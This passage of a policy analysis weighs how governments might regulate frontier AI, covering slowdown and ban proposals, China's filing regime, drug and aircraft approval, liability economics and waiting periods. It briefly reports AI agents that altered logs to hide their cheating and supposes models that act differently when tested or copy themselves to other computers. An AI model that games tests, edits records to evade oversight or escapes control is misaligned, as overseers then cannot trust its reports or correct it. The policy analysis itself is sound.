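Both companies have slowed down a little. OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests. But *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that the company then released Astra even though outside testers had said they couldn't tell whether the model was safe. A company that holds back loses customers and researchers to its rivals, and OpenAI's safety framework lets it relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Product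 liability is also a weak check on a model that nobody has bought, though victims of an escape could sue for negligence. According to thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants to keep existing liability law and add regulation to it.

### Banning superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want to ban the most powerful systems. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). A company that broke the ban could be forced to dissolve, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

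The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, narrowed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary released with their September 3 announcement, included systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. That wording could arguably have banned models already on sale. By September 23 the definition covered an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", as quoted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. It also covered any AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

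The narrower definition is still hard to apply. The sponsors don't specify in their summary whether an AI must outperform an average person, a leading expert or a whole team, and a developer can't safely test whether its model could overthrow a government. The bill's effect would depend mainly on the pause and the new department's rules. Casar told reporters that the bill also targets AI that builds more advanced AI without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. That rule might be easier to enforce, because inspectors can observe who or what is doing the research. Trump told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence," so the bill has little chance while he is president.

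In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has proposed a bill to ban superintelligence, but bills from individual MPs rarely pass without government support. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to begin with an international agreement. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supports the idea.

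Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). A parliamentary committee had called for such a law in September. An international agreement could reach developers that Britain can't regulate alone, but principles don't give inspectors the legal power to enter a data centre. Britain could pass a law while it negotiates, especially since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

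### What would officials need to see?

A model's release is public, but its training and internal use are not, so officials overseeing those stages would need people or monitoring tools inside the company, perhaps permanently. Mother Jones reports that six METR staff now have "employee-like" access to Anthropic, but only because the company allows it. According to thezvi, Anthropic and OpenAI have not given the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

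Bank supervision could be a model for overseeing AI developers before release. Government examiners already work inside the largest American banks and don't need the banks' permission to be there. Because there are only about five frontier developers, a similar system wouldn't need many inspectors, though they would be expensive to hire. Some duties also need less monitoring. For example, a risk assessment is due when training or internal use begins, so an inspector can check it then.

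A waiting period is harder to police because inspectors must know what staff and agents do with the new model every day. They would probably rely on computer logs. In July, OpenAI's agents altered some logs to hide their cheating, although investigators found no sign that the agents had changed the original records. Companies would therefore need to keep the records where their models couldn't edit them.

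### Where would the line be?

Amodei accepts that AI has helped to improve AI for years, often in mundane ways such as writing code to filter data. The danger is a model that builds its successor without people understanding the work, and there is no obvious point at which routine help becomes that. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier. Anthropic's 14-day rule also exempts safety research, and the company decides for itself which projects qualify.

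Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that case-by-case decisions will fail because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. They warn of "safety-washing", in which companies carry on as before with official approval, Common Dreams reports. Lifland agrees that disputed judgements are unavoidable, but would rather the government made them than the companies.

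Lifland's group prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, as California's November proposals would allow. Officials can count chips more easily than they can measure capability. They would still have to distinguish computing used for research from computing used to serve customers, and they would need to lower the cap as methods improved.

### Research and rivals abroad

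Slowing the best models could delay medical research and other useful work. Existing models would remain available, though, and Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that today's capabilities could support years of innovation and growth. A rule aimed at a handful of companies would also leave most academic research unaffected. Safety researchers might be the most directly affected because they need access to the newest models, so an exemption for their work makes sense even though companies could abuse it.

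American rules wouldn't bind Chinese developers, and Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement. Amodei opposes a full pause partly for this reason, but believes the United States can take reasonable precautions if it also restricts China's access to advanced chips. Lifland is less confident that a domestic slowdown would be enough. Making the risk very small would take many years in Lifland's view, much longer than the American lead.

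The AI Futures Project therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and then negotiate a joint slowdown with China. If negotiations failed, Lifland wants American companies to resume work as slowly as they can without losing their lead. The two governments have taken a much smaller step by agreeing to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

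## What does compulsory approval look like where it exists?

Since 2023 China has made companies go through a government review before they offer a chatbot to the public. The review mainly tests for forbidden speech, so it is better evidence about how a compulsory system runs than about whether one prevents disasters. The United States has decades of experience with approving drugs and aircraft, and researchers there have measured some of the harm caused by delay and error.

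### Who has to file in China

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Under Article 17, a service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must carry out a security assessment and file with the government. In practice, regulators apply that phrase to almost any public chatbot. Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use AI without offering it to the mainland public, so a company can train a model and use it internally without filing.

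Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？* describes two routes. A company that trains its own model, or runs an open-weight model that nobody has filed, generally needs a full national filing. A company whose app simply calls a model that someone else has filed needs only to register with the local internet regulator. Connecting the app to a library of documents doesn't usually change its status. Substantial retraining can, but officials haven't published a threshold.

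For a full filing, the company assesses its own service and sends the results, with an account of its training data and safeguards, to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Provincial officials check the documents and test the model before the application goes to the CAC in Beijing. The Measures set no deadline for this review, but lawyers who handle filings commonly tell clients to allow three to six months. A company may not launch without the filing, so it works much like an approval, although officials don't call it a licence.

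By the end of October 2026, 1,245 services had completed China's national filing and local offices had registered 955 applications, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). National filings stood at 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), so regulators cleared about 50 services a month in 2026. These totals leave out failed submissions, so readers can't work out how strict the review is.

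### What the Chinese review tests

Companies base their assessments on a national standard that took effect in November 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It lists 31 risks:

| Group | Risks | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion or separatism, pornography, harmful false information |
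| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, gender, age or occupation |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, breach of privacy |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate medical information |

The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 on each risk in the first two groups and 20 on each of the others, and updates it every month. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. The company also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse to discuss politics.

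None of the 31 risks specifically covers helping to make a biological weapon, breaking into a network or escaping human control. The pass mark would make little sense for such dangers anyway, because a model would pass even if it gave a working pathogen recipe to one in ten people who asked.

*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, warns that AI which improves itself may escape human control, but it is non-binding guidance. Chinese regulators have started drafting a compulsory safety standard for AI agents, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. A state-backed testing institution has added frontier risks to its safety benchmark, the newsletter AI Safety in China reports.

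*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes that China add tests for dangerous capabilities before release, with safeguards planned in advance for each level of danger. A LessWrong post about the paper argues that Chinese regulators could easily enforce these requirements because they already impose far more demanding rules on content. The regulators have the legal means to do so, but checking whether a chatbot can design a pathogen takes much more expertise than checking whether it insults a national hero.

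### After a Chinese service launches

Officials can inspect a service and make the company explain its training data and algorithms. They can order the company to suspend the service if it refuses to correct a fault or if the fault is serious. Under a 2025 technical guide, companies should immediately report some serious incidents, such as a data leak affecting more than 10,000 users, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. The national standard calls for a new safety assessment after an important update, but the company does the assessment itself.

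Many companies have evidently ignored the rules. Mondaq reports that officials took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents in the first stage of a campaign that began in April 2026. That is over six times the number of products that have ever filed or registered, although failure to do so was only one of the campaign's targets.

Companies that did file haven't necessarily run safe services either. On December 6 the Ministry of Public Security described this year's police inspections of filed and registered services. More than 60% of the inspected companies had problems with where their training data came from or how they labelled or used it, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题*. Attackers could get round some models' safeguards and extract personal data or passwords. The ministry said that most operators had concentrated on stopping models from producing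 the wrong content, and that filing is an entry procedure, not proof of safety. One would expect roughly this result, because the review mainly tests models' outputs.

A planned national law might widen the system. On November 3 a planning official promised faster work on a comprehensive AI law and on safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Standards that covered training and internal use would fill the largest gap in the present rules, but the government hasn't published a draft. The cabinet's plan for 2026 called for faster AI legislation but didn't include an AI law among the 14 bills to be submitted, according to National Law Review's *China’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). Three groups of legal scholars have published proposals for such a law, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors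 and lays out AI agent threats*, but these have no legal force.

### What drug approval catches, and what it costs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug. The company has to produce the evidence, in stages that grow larger as the drug looks safer:

| Stage | People who take the drug | Main question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory and animal tests | None | Is it safe enough to try on people? |
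| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | What dose can people tolerate? |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Does it seem to work, and what are the side effects? |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Do the benefits outweigh the harms? |
| FDA review | None | Does the evidence justify approval? |

Human trials usually take years, and only about one drug in ten that enters them reaches the market. The FDA aims to finish a standard review in ten months, or six for a drug that could be a major improvement. For a drug with a new active ingredient, those periods begin two months after the company applies.

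Serious problems still emerge after approval. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 71 (32%) were withdrawn for safety reasons, got a new warning of the most serious kind or were the subject of an FDA safety alert. Only three were withdrawn. The median time from approval to the first such event was 4.2 years. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and Merck withdrew it five years later because it raised the risk of heart attacks. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

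Delaying a drug's approval also harms people, though nobody can identify the patients who would have lived. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, in return for faster decisions. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Its extreme upper estimate of the harm from drugs later withdrawn was 56,000 years. Faster review was therefore probably worthwhile, but the FDA achieved it by adding staff and still required trials.

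The deadlines that came with the fees may have caused some mistakes. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn or to get a serious warning later. FDA staff disputed the analysis. If the analysis is right, it counts against OpenAI's proposal to let a developer release a model whenever CAISI misses its deadline, because testers would face the same pressure to finish.

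The best standard of evidence also depends on the disease. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated that the usual statistical standard is too strict for the deadliest diseases that lack good treatments and too loose for some milder ones.

### Aircraft, and what went wrong with the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design, then the factory's production system, then each finished plane. Certifying a completely new design typically takes five to nine years. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in this system, overseen by an FAA office with a few dozen staff.

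Boeing's 737 MAX updated a plane the FAA had first certified in 1967, so the review concentrated on the changes. One of them was MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. Boeing first designed MCAS to move part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. After test flights, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees but didn't send the FAA a revised safety assessment, and key FAA officials didn't learn of the change. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and most pilots had never heard of the software. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

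A faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. The FAA told airlines how pilots should respond but left the MAX in service, although its own analysis suggested that the plane might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed and killed 157 people. China grounded the plane the next day, and the FAA grounded it two days after that. The MAX did not carry American passengers again until the end of 2020.

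The bigger failure behind the crashes was that Boeing changed a dangerous part of the design after assessing it, and the people responsible for the final decision didn't know. Delegation alone doesn't explain the crashes, since American manufacturers have helped to certify planes for decades and flying has become extremely safe. In 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf.

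Drug and aircraft approval depend on an agreed test, a stable product, evidence that predicts harm in use, capable reviewers, and power to act after approval. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell concluded that a simple copy of such a system would suit frontier models poorly. They thought better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could solve some of the problems.

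### Is there an agreed test?

Aircraft engineers design airliners so that a failure that would destroy the plane should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A drug trial compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who don't, usually for one disease, so reviewers can weigh the benefit for that disease against the side effects. A frontier model has no single purpose, so a reviewer would have to weigh a small chance of a cyberattack against help with homework, medical research and its many other uses.

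Carpenter and Ezell emphasise that for some AI harms, nobody knows the probabilities or even all the ways the harm could happen. China avoids this problem by testing for things its officials can recognise. For frontier models, tests of hacking ability come closest to that, such as those the British institute AISI runs on simulated networks. There is no accepted test for loss of control, so an official who refused approval on that ground would be relying on personal judgement.

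A flawed test with clear rules might still be better than no test. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, opposes drug-style approval for AI, which he expects to bring political favouritism and capture by large companies. But he argues that the FDA at least has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, whereas the US government did not do so when it forced Anthropic's models offline in June. This is a reasonable argument for formal approval over secret negotiation, though published reasons can still rest on a poor test.

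### What if the product keeps changing?

Frontier models keep changing after release, whereas a pill has the same chemical composition in every bottle, and an airline needs a further certificate to make a major change to a plane's design, such as a different engine. A model that can't send email when officials approve it may be running a company's accounts a month later. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask what the regulator would be approving, and which of the many companies involved would be responsible for it.

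China's two routes partly address this, because a new public app has to register even if the underlying model hasn't changed. But registration doesn't mean anyone retests the model with the app's tools, and a regulator that tried to do so for every combination would never finish.

The FDA has a more promising method for medical devices that contain AI. Since 2022, US law has let a manufacturer submit a plan describing the updates it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those updates without applying again. A frontier developer could get similar permission for routine fixes, but would have to apply again for a new type of tool or a large rise in a test score. The method works for a device that reads X-rays because the manufacturer can predict what an update will do, which frontier developers often can't. If a developer decided for itself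 that a change was minor, a case like MCAS could happen again.

Review time is a related problem. At the rate METR estimates, the length of tasks the best models can complete would grow almost sevenfold in the ten months of a standard drug review. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, has called for reviews of "a few days or a few weeks" (quoted in Carvao 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*). That may be enough time to test a model's hacking ability, but not to run anything like a Phase 3 drug trial.

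### Do the tests predict harm in use?

Statisticians have a simple rule for rare side effects. If *n* patients take a drug and none has a certain reaction,

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence.

A trial of 3,000 patients can therefore rule out reactions more common than about 1 in 1,000, but not rarer ones. Similarly, a chatbot that has given 2,000 harmless answers could still give up to 1,500 harmful ones in every million.

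The real position is worse for models because the rule depends on later users resembling those in the test. Patients don't try to provoke side effects, but attackers look for requests that the testers missed and can keep trying. If each attempt to get past a safeguard has a 1-in-1,000 chance of working, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Unlike a drug or a wing, a model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

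An AI model can also harm people who have never used it, for example if an agent copies itself to other computers. Vioxx, by contrast, mainly harmed patients who took it. A small pilot release of a model therefore isn't necessarily a small risk, even though it might seem equivalent to an early drug trial.

### Who would do the reviewing?

A company pays the FDA more than $4 million to review a typical new drug. CAISI's annual budget is $10 million, little more than two such fees. Charging frontier developers for reviews would be easy because they are few and wealthy, but an agency that depends on fees from a handful of companies may hesitate to upset them.

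Expertise is scarcer than money. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both the United States and China, the government bodies with authority over AI lack the skills to evaluate frontier models. A World Internet Conference survey of 24 countries found that most were better prepared institutionally than for technical evaluation. A new approval agency would probably have to delegate much of the work to developers or private evaluators. Boeing's history suggests that the agency would then need enough engineers of its own to notice when a developer had left something out, and a rule requiring developers to report every change to a dangerous capability.

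### What can officials do after approval?

The FDA learns about rare side effects from reports by companies, doctors and patients, and can change a drug's label or withdraw approval. Airlines and aircraft manufacturers must report many faults, and independent investigators examine crashes. Oversight of frontier AI is much weaker. Fewer than 30% of the countries in the World Internet Conference's survey had relatively stable systems for reporting AI incidents and near misses.

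A regulator that learned of a fault in a hosted model could correct a mistaken approval faster than the FAA can ground a fleet, but it couldn't do the same for an open-weight model. China's filing rules don't address this difference, since they apply to services for the mainland public and not to weights as such. They don't clearly cover a Chinese developer that publishes its weights for download abroad. Before publication, reviewers of open weights would need to find the kind of faults that, in drugs, take a median of four years to appear.

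## Is it better to approve first or to enforce afterwards?

Drug and aircraft regulators approve a product before anyone can buy it, and they act again if it turns out to be dangerous. Governments already have some ways to act against a frontier model after release, so the practical question is whether adding approval would prevent enough harm to outweigh its drawbacks.

### Four tests from the economics of accidents

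Economists have compared the two approaches since the 1980s, mostly with polluters, drivers and manufacturers in mind. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) set out the standard analysis. Under liability, a company that causes harm pays for it afterwards. Under regulation, it must meet a safety standard whether or not anyone gets hurt. In Shavell's analysis, the better choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

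One advantage of liability is that it usually requires the government to know less than regulation does. A court that holds companies strictly liable only has to measure the harm that happened, while a regulator has to work out beforehand which precautions are worth their cost, as Shavell explained in *Liability for Accidents* (2005). Developers know more than officials about how they trained a model, but they often can't predict what it will be able to do, and they lack officials' classified knowledge about weapons. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell showed that regulation can help when companies underestimate a danger that officials understand better. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout thinks AI companies are prone to this mistake because many are young firms with overconfident founders.

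Liability also works badly if a company can't pay or nobody sues it. In Shavell's model, the amount a company expects to pay for a risk is

chance of harm × chance of a lawsuit × the smaller of the harm and the company's assets.

Suppose a model made by Larch, the invented developer from earlier sections, has a 1% chance of doing $50 billion of damage, which is an expected loss of $500 million. If Larch has $20 billion in assets and there is an even chance that victims sue and win, it expects to pay only $100 million. It would refuse to spend $200 million on a safeguard that removed the danger, even though that would be worth $500 million to everyone else.

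Trout examined whether developers could pay a $20 billion judgment, because that is about the most that insurers could cover for one company. On mid-2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could have paid it. Most start-ups would probably have gone bankrupt, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have needed more money from investors. Those two companies have since grown enough that they could probably survive such a judgment, but not the cost of a pandemic.

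Insurance doesn't currently fill the gap. Trout found that standard policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, proposes making the leading developers buy cover for catastrophes from a specialised insurer, ideally one they own together. According to Shavell's 2005 survey, compulsory insurance improves safety only if the insurer can see what precautions a company takes and charge accordingly. Otherwise the company becomes less careful, because the insurer pays for the harm it causes.

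A developer may escape a lawsuit because nobody can trace the harm to its model. Someone who plans an attack with downloaded weights leaves no record on the developer's servers. Using a hosted model does leave records, but the developer holds them.

Liability is cheaper to run when accidents are rare, because it costs little until one happens, while an approval office costs money every year. This difference matters less for frontier AI than for most industries because there are so few releases. An office that spent $100 million and reviewed 20 models a year would spend $5 million on each.

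Shavell concluded that liability is suited to ordinary accidents, while serious hazards to health or the environment need direct rules. By that reasoning, courts can deal with a chatbot's bad tax advice, but a model that could help someone make a pathogen needs rules before anything goes wrong. The legal scholar Matthew Scherer, quoted in *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025), argued that even if an AI system is hard to control once it exists, its development is no harder to regulate.

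Regulation in Shavell's sense includes rules that don't require prior approval, such as speed limits. The EU's AI Act likewise requires developers to assess risks but not to get permission before release. Shavell's four tests support duties like these at least as well as they support licensing. Supporters of approval therefore also have to show that officials would act too late if they waited until after release.

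### How rules and lawsuits can reinforce each other

Shavell found that combining the two methods is usually best. In his formal model, the regulator can't tell how dangerous each company is, so it sets the same minimum standard for all of them. That standard is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous. The threat of lawsuits leads the more dangerous companies to exceed the minimum, so the regulator can set it lower than it would without lawsuits. If the threat is too weak to make any company exceed the minimum, lawsuits add nothing.

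Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) reached a similar conclusion for a different reason in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*. Under negligence law, a company pays only if a court decides that it took too little care, and the company often can't predict how much care the court will demand. If the company is nearly sure of the standard, it tends to take slightly too much care, because a little extra greatly reduces its risk of losing. If it is very unsure, it tends to take too little, because extra care does little to reduce that risk.

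Suppose Larch thinks a court might require anything from nothing to $200 million of safety testing, with every amount equally likely. Each extra $10 million of testing cuts its chance of losing a lawsuit by five percentage points. Now suppose a regulator requires at least $40 million of testing, and no court would accept less. The uncertain range shrinks to $160 million, and each extra $10 million cuts the chance of losing by 6.25 percentage points, so Larch has more reason than before to exceed the minimum. The regulator should therefore set the minimum below the level of care it wants, because fear of lawsuits will lead Larch to do more than the minimum. But if that fear was already making Larch test too much, a minimum would lead it to waste even more on testing.

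In an earlier version of the argument, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) gave genetic engineering as an example of a technology for which the legal standard was very uncertain. Frontier AI looks similar today, since courts have hardly begun to decide how much testing a developer owes the public.

The argument depends on the strong assumptions that everyone knows the regulatory standard and that officials enforce it without error. Nobody could promise error-free enforcement with present AI tests. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, a comment on the 1990 paper, showed that the argument also needs an extra premise, which they called mild. Courts must also be free to demand more than the regulator did, so a law that protected approved models from lawsuits would remove the benefit of having both regulation and liability.

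Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, consider a problem that the older papers leave out. Fear of liability can stop experiments that would have helped other people. They recommend removing liability for activities with very large benefits to others, and lenient approval wherever governments require approval. The first recommendation is hard to apply to frontier models, which might produce both medical discoveries and disasters. The second fits well with the low minimum that Kolstad and colleagues recommend.

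### When does approval pay for itself?

If officials can already act after a model's release, also requiring approval beforehand stops some dangerous models earlier, but it delays every model and sometimes blocks a sound one. The decision depends on how large these effects are.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p | Chance that a model has a severe flaw | 1% |
| H | Harm the flaw would do if nobody acted | $50 billion |
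| s | Share of severe flaws that the test catches | 50% |
| r | Share of the harm that action after release prevents | 80% for a hosted model, 0% for open weights |
| D | Cost of delaying the model for the test | $100 million |
| f | Share of sound models that officials wrongly block | 2% |
| B | Benefit that each sound model would bring | $1 billion |

Without approval, the expected harm is p(1 − r)H. The test prevents a share s of it. Approval is therefore worth adding when

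p(1 − r)sH > D + (1 − p)fB.

Approval costs about $120 million, of which $100 million comes from the delay and $20 million from sound models that never reach the public. It saves $50 million for the hosted model, which is less than it costs, but $250 million for open weights, which makes it worthwhile.

These figures are invented, and modest changes can reverse the results. Approval of the hosted model would be worthwhile if the chance of a severe flaw were above about 2.4%, or if action after release prevented less than about 52% of the harm. The second condition is quite plausible for biological weapons, because users keep any advice the model gave them before it was switched off.

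False alarms would also be common. Among 10,000 models, the test would catch 50 of the 100 flawed ones and wrongly block 198 of the 9,900 safe ones. About four in five blocked models would be safe, so developers would need a quick way to appeal.

The formula leaves out how companies respond. A developer might take more care before the test, because failing would delay its launch. But it might take less care if it expected official approval to help it in court. The formula also holds the quality of the test fixed, but large developers might persuade officials to adopt easier tests, or tests that their smaller rivals find hard to pass.

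Two other omissions make approval look better than it is. The share s should count only the flaws that companies wouldn't fix after voluntary testing. If voluntary testing led companies to fix half of the flaws, the saving for open weights would fall to $125 million, barely more than the cost. The tests may also mostly catch flaws that users would report within days of release, and officials could then prevent much of the harm without prior approval.

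The answer depends most on the worst case. If that were the million-death pandemic considered earlier, valued at $13 trillion, requiring prior approval of the hosted model would be worth its cost at any chance of a severe flaw above about 1 in 11,000. Nobody can measure a probability that small for a new model, so reasonable people who agree on every other number could still reach opposite conclusions.

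### Third Way's case for vetting

Sexton (2026) wrote *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way. Sexton wants the United States to check whether each frontier model is safe before its public release, and to block those that fail. Sexton argues that a government veto over releases is "already the status quo", as the June order against Anthropic showed. A law would at least apply one known process to everyone, which voluntary testing can't do.

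Sexton also proposes limits on the power. A decision to block a model would have a time limit, officials would explain their reasoning as far as secrecy allowed, and the process would have to be affordable for smaller competitors. Congress would give CAISI at least $100 million a year. Sexton puts its current budget at $15 million, while the Associated Press reported $10 million.

The memo identifies a gap in the FRONTIER Act, which doesn't require anyone to review each new model before release and decide whether to block it.

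Sexton's memo wrongly lists cars, along with medicines and nuclear technology, among the products that the United States vets before sale. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the government tests some of them and can order recalls, so cars are a precedent for enforcing afterwards.

Sexton wants evaluators to answer the question "Is this model safe to release?", but no existing test can answer it. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from a free-market think tank, objects that developers can't eliminate hallucinations (confident false answers) from their own models, so a government certificate would offer at most a false sense of security. That is a good reason not to call a model safe, but a weaker one for not checking whether it can break into a well-defended network, because testers can check that reasonably well. Sexton accepts that approval would be an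 assessment rather than a scientific fact, and wants oversight to continue after release. The memo also concedes that a government agency could be slow and that a president could misuse its power over releases.

### Delay, favouritism and speech

Castro argued against pre-approval in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, written in May 2026 for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank. Castro pointed out that developers often build a new model within months, while aircraft reviews take years.

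A delay of that length would be ruinous, but the reviews proposed in Washington have been much shorter. An early draft of Trump's executive order reportedly had a 90-day review, which the White House dropped after lobbying by Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, according to AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026). The order he signed has a voluntary review of up to 30 days. If a 30-day delay costs $100 million, as in the example above, a 90-day delay costs $300 million, which is more than approval would save even for open weights. Castro's objection is therefore strong against a 90-day review but fairly weak against one of a week or two.

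Delaying release may also fail to reduce some risks. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, quoted by Encode AI, said that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use models internally. She said that barriers to release "would do nothing to solve that problem" and would keep outsiders from examining the model for longer. An approval rule that covered internal use would avoid this objection, but it would cost more to enforce.

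Castro's second objection is favouritism. If companies needed permission, they would put more effort into pleasing officials and less into building better models. Castro asked what would have happened in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon if the government could have held up all the company's commercial releases. Londoño, of the libertarian Cato Institute, adds that officials are especially tempted to punish AI companies because their products create expressive content.

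The California ruling that the government had retaliated against Anthropic supports this fear, but the government did not need an approval law to retaliate. Londoño considers the present informal system even worse than formal licensing. He wants Congress to write rules that apply only to significant risks, with checks on the officials who use them. Sexton wants much the same safeguards, but the two disagree about whether a company should need permission at all.

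An approval law would reduce favouritism only if it also restricted the government's existing powers. Otherwise a president who disliked a company could target it with export controls, a supply-chain designation or a slow approval, whichever was easiest.

Castro's third objection is that requiring approval would restrain speech in advance. Even the narrow review of books by former national security officials has led to years of disputes over delays. The constitutional argument is strongest for published weights, where approval is also most useful under the formula. A legislature that exempted published weights to avoid a lawsuit would lose the best reason for requiring approval.

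Finally, Castro argues that attackers would use foreign models instead. Suppose 60% of the harm from an American open-weight model would happen anyway, because an equally capable foreign model was available to download. Approval would then prevent $100 million of expected harm instead of $250 million, and would no longer be worth its cost. This argument doesn't apply to the first model with a new dangerous ability, since attackers can't yet get that ability anywhere else.

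Castro would rather fix insecure software and give CAISI more money for voluntary tests. Both would be useful whether or not Congress required approval. But better software wouldn't protect anyone from a pathogen, and voluntary tests help only if companies act on the results. The Belfer Center found few public signs that they do.

### Notice and a waiting period

Several designs fall between a full licence and no approval, including one that resembles American merger law. Companies planning a large merger notify the government and usually wait 30 days, and officials who want to stop the deal normally have to persuade a court. Under a similar rule, Larch would hand over its model, wait, and release it unless the government sued. This would partly answer the objection about speech, because the government would have to prove its case.

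The design works best when tests are quick. Suppose a ten-day wait costs $33 million and officials wrongly block only 0.5% of sound models, because they must convince a judge. The total cost is then about $38 million. If the test still catches half of all severe flaws, approval is worth the cost even for the hosted model, where it prevents $50 million of expected harm. If testers who have to hurry catch only 30%, it prevents $30 million, which is less than it costs.

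In September, Senate negotiators were discussing another way to involve judges, according to a Reuters report that Ya Libnan reprinted as *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Developers would owe a "duty of care" to take reasonable steps against harm. The commerce secretary could demand proof and send government auditors to test their products, and companies could go to federal court if the government blocked a release. This would apply something like a negligence standard before anyone got hurt. But Reuters couldn't establish what would count as reasonable, and in Kolstad and colleagues' model, uncertainty about the legal standard leads companies to take too little care. The secretary could reduce that uncertainty by publishing a minimum set of tests.

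### Staged release

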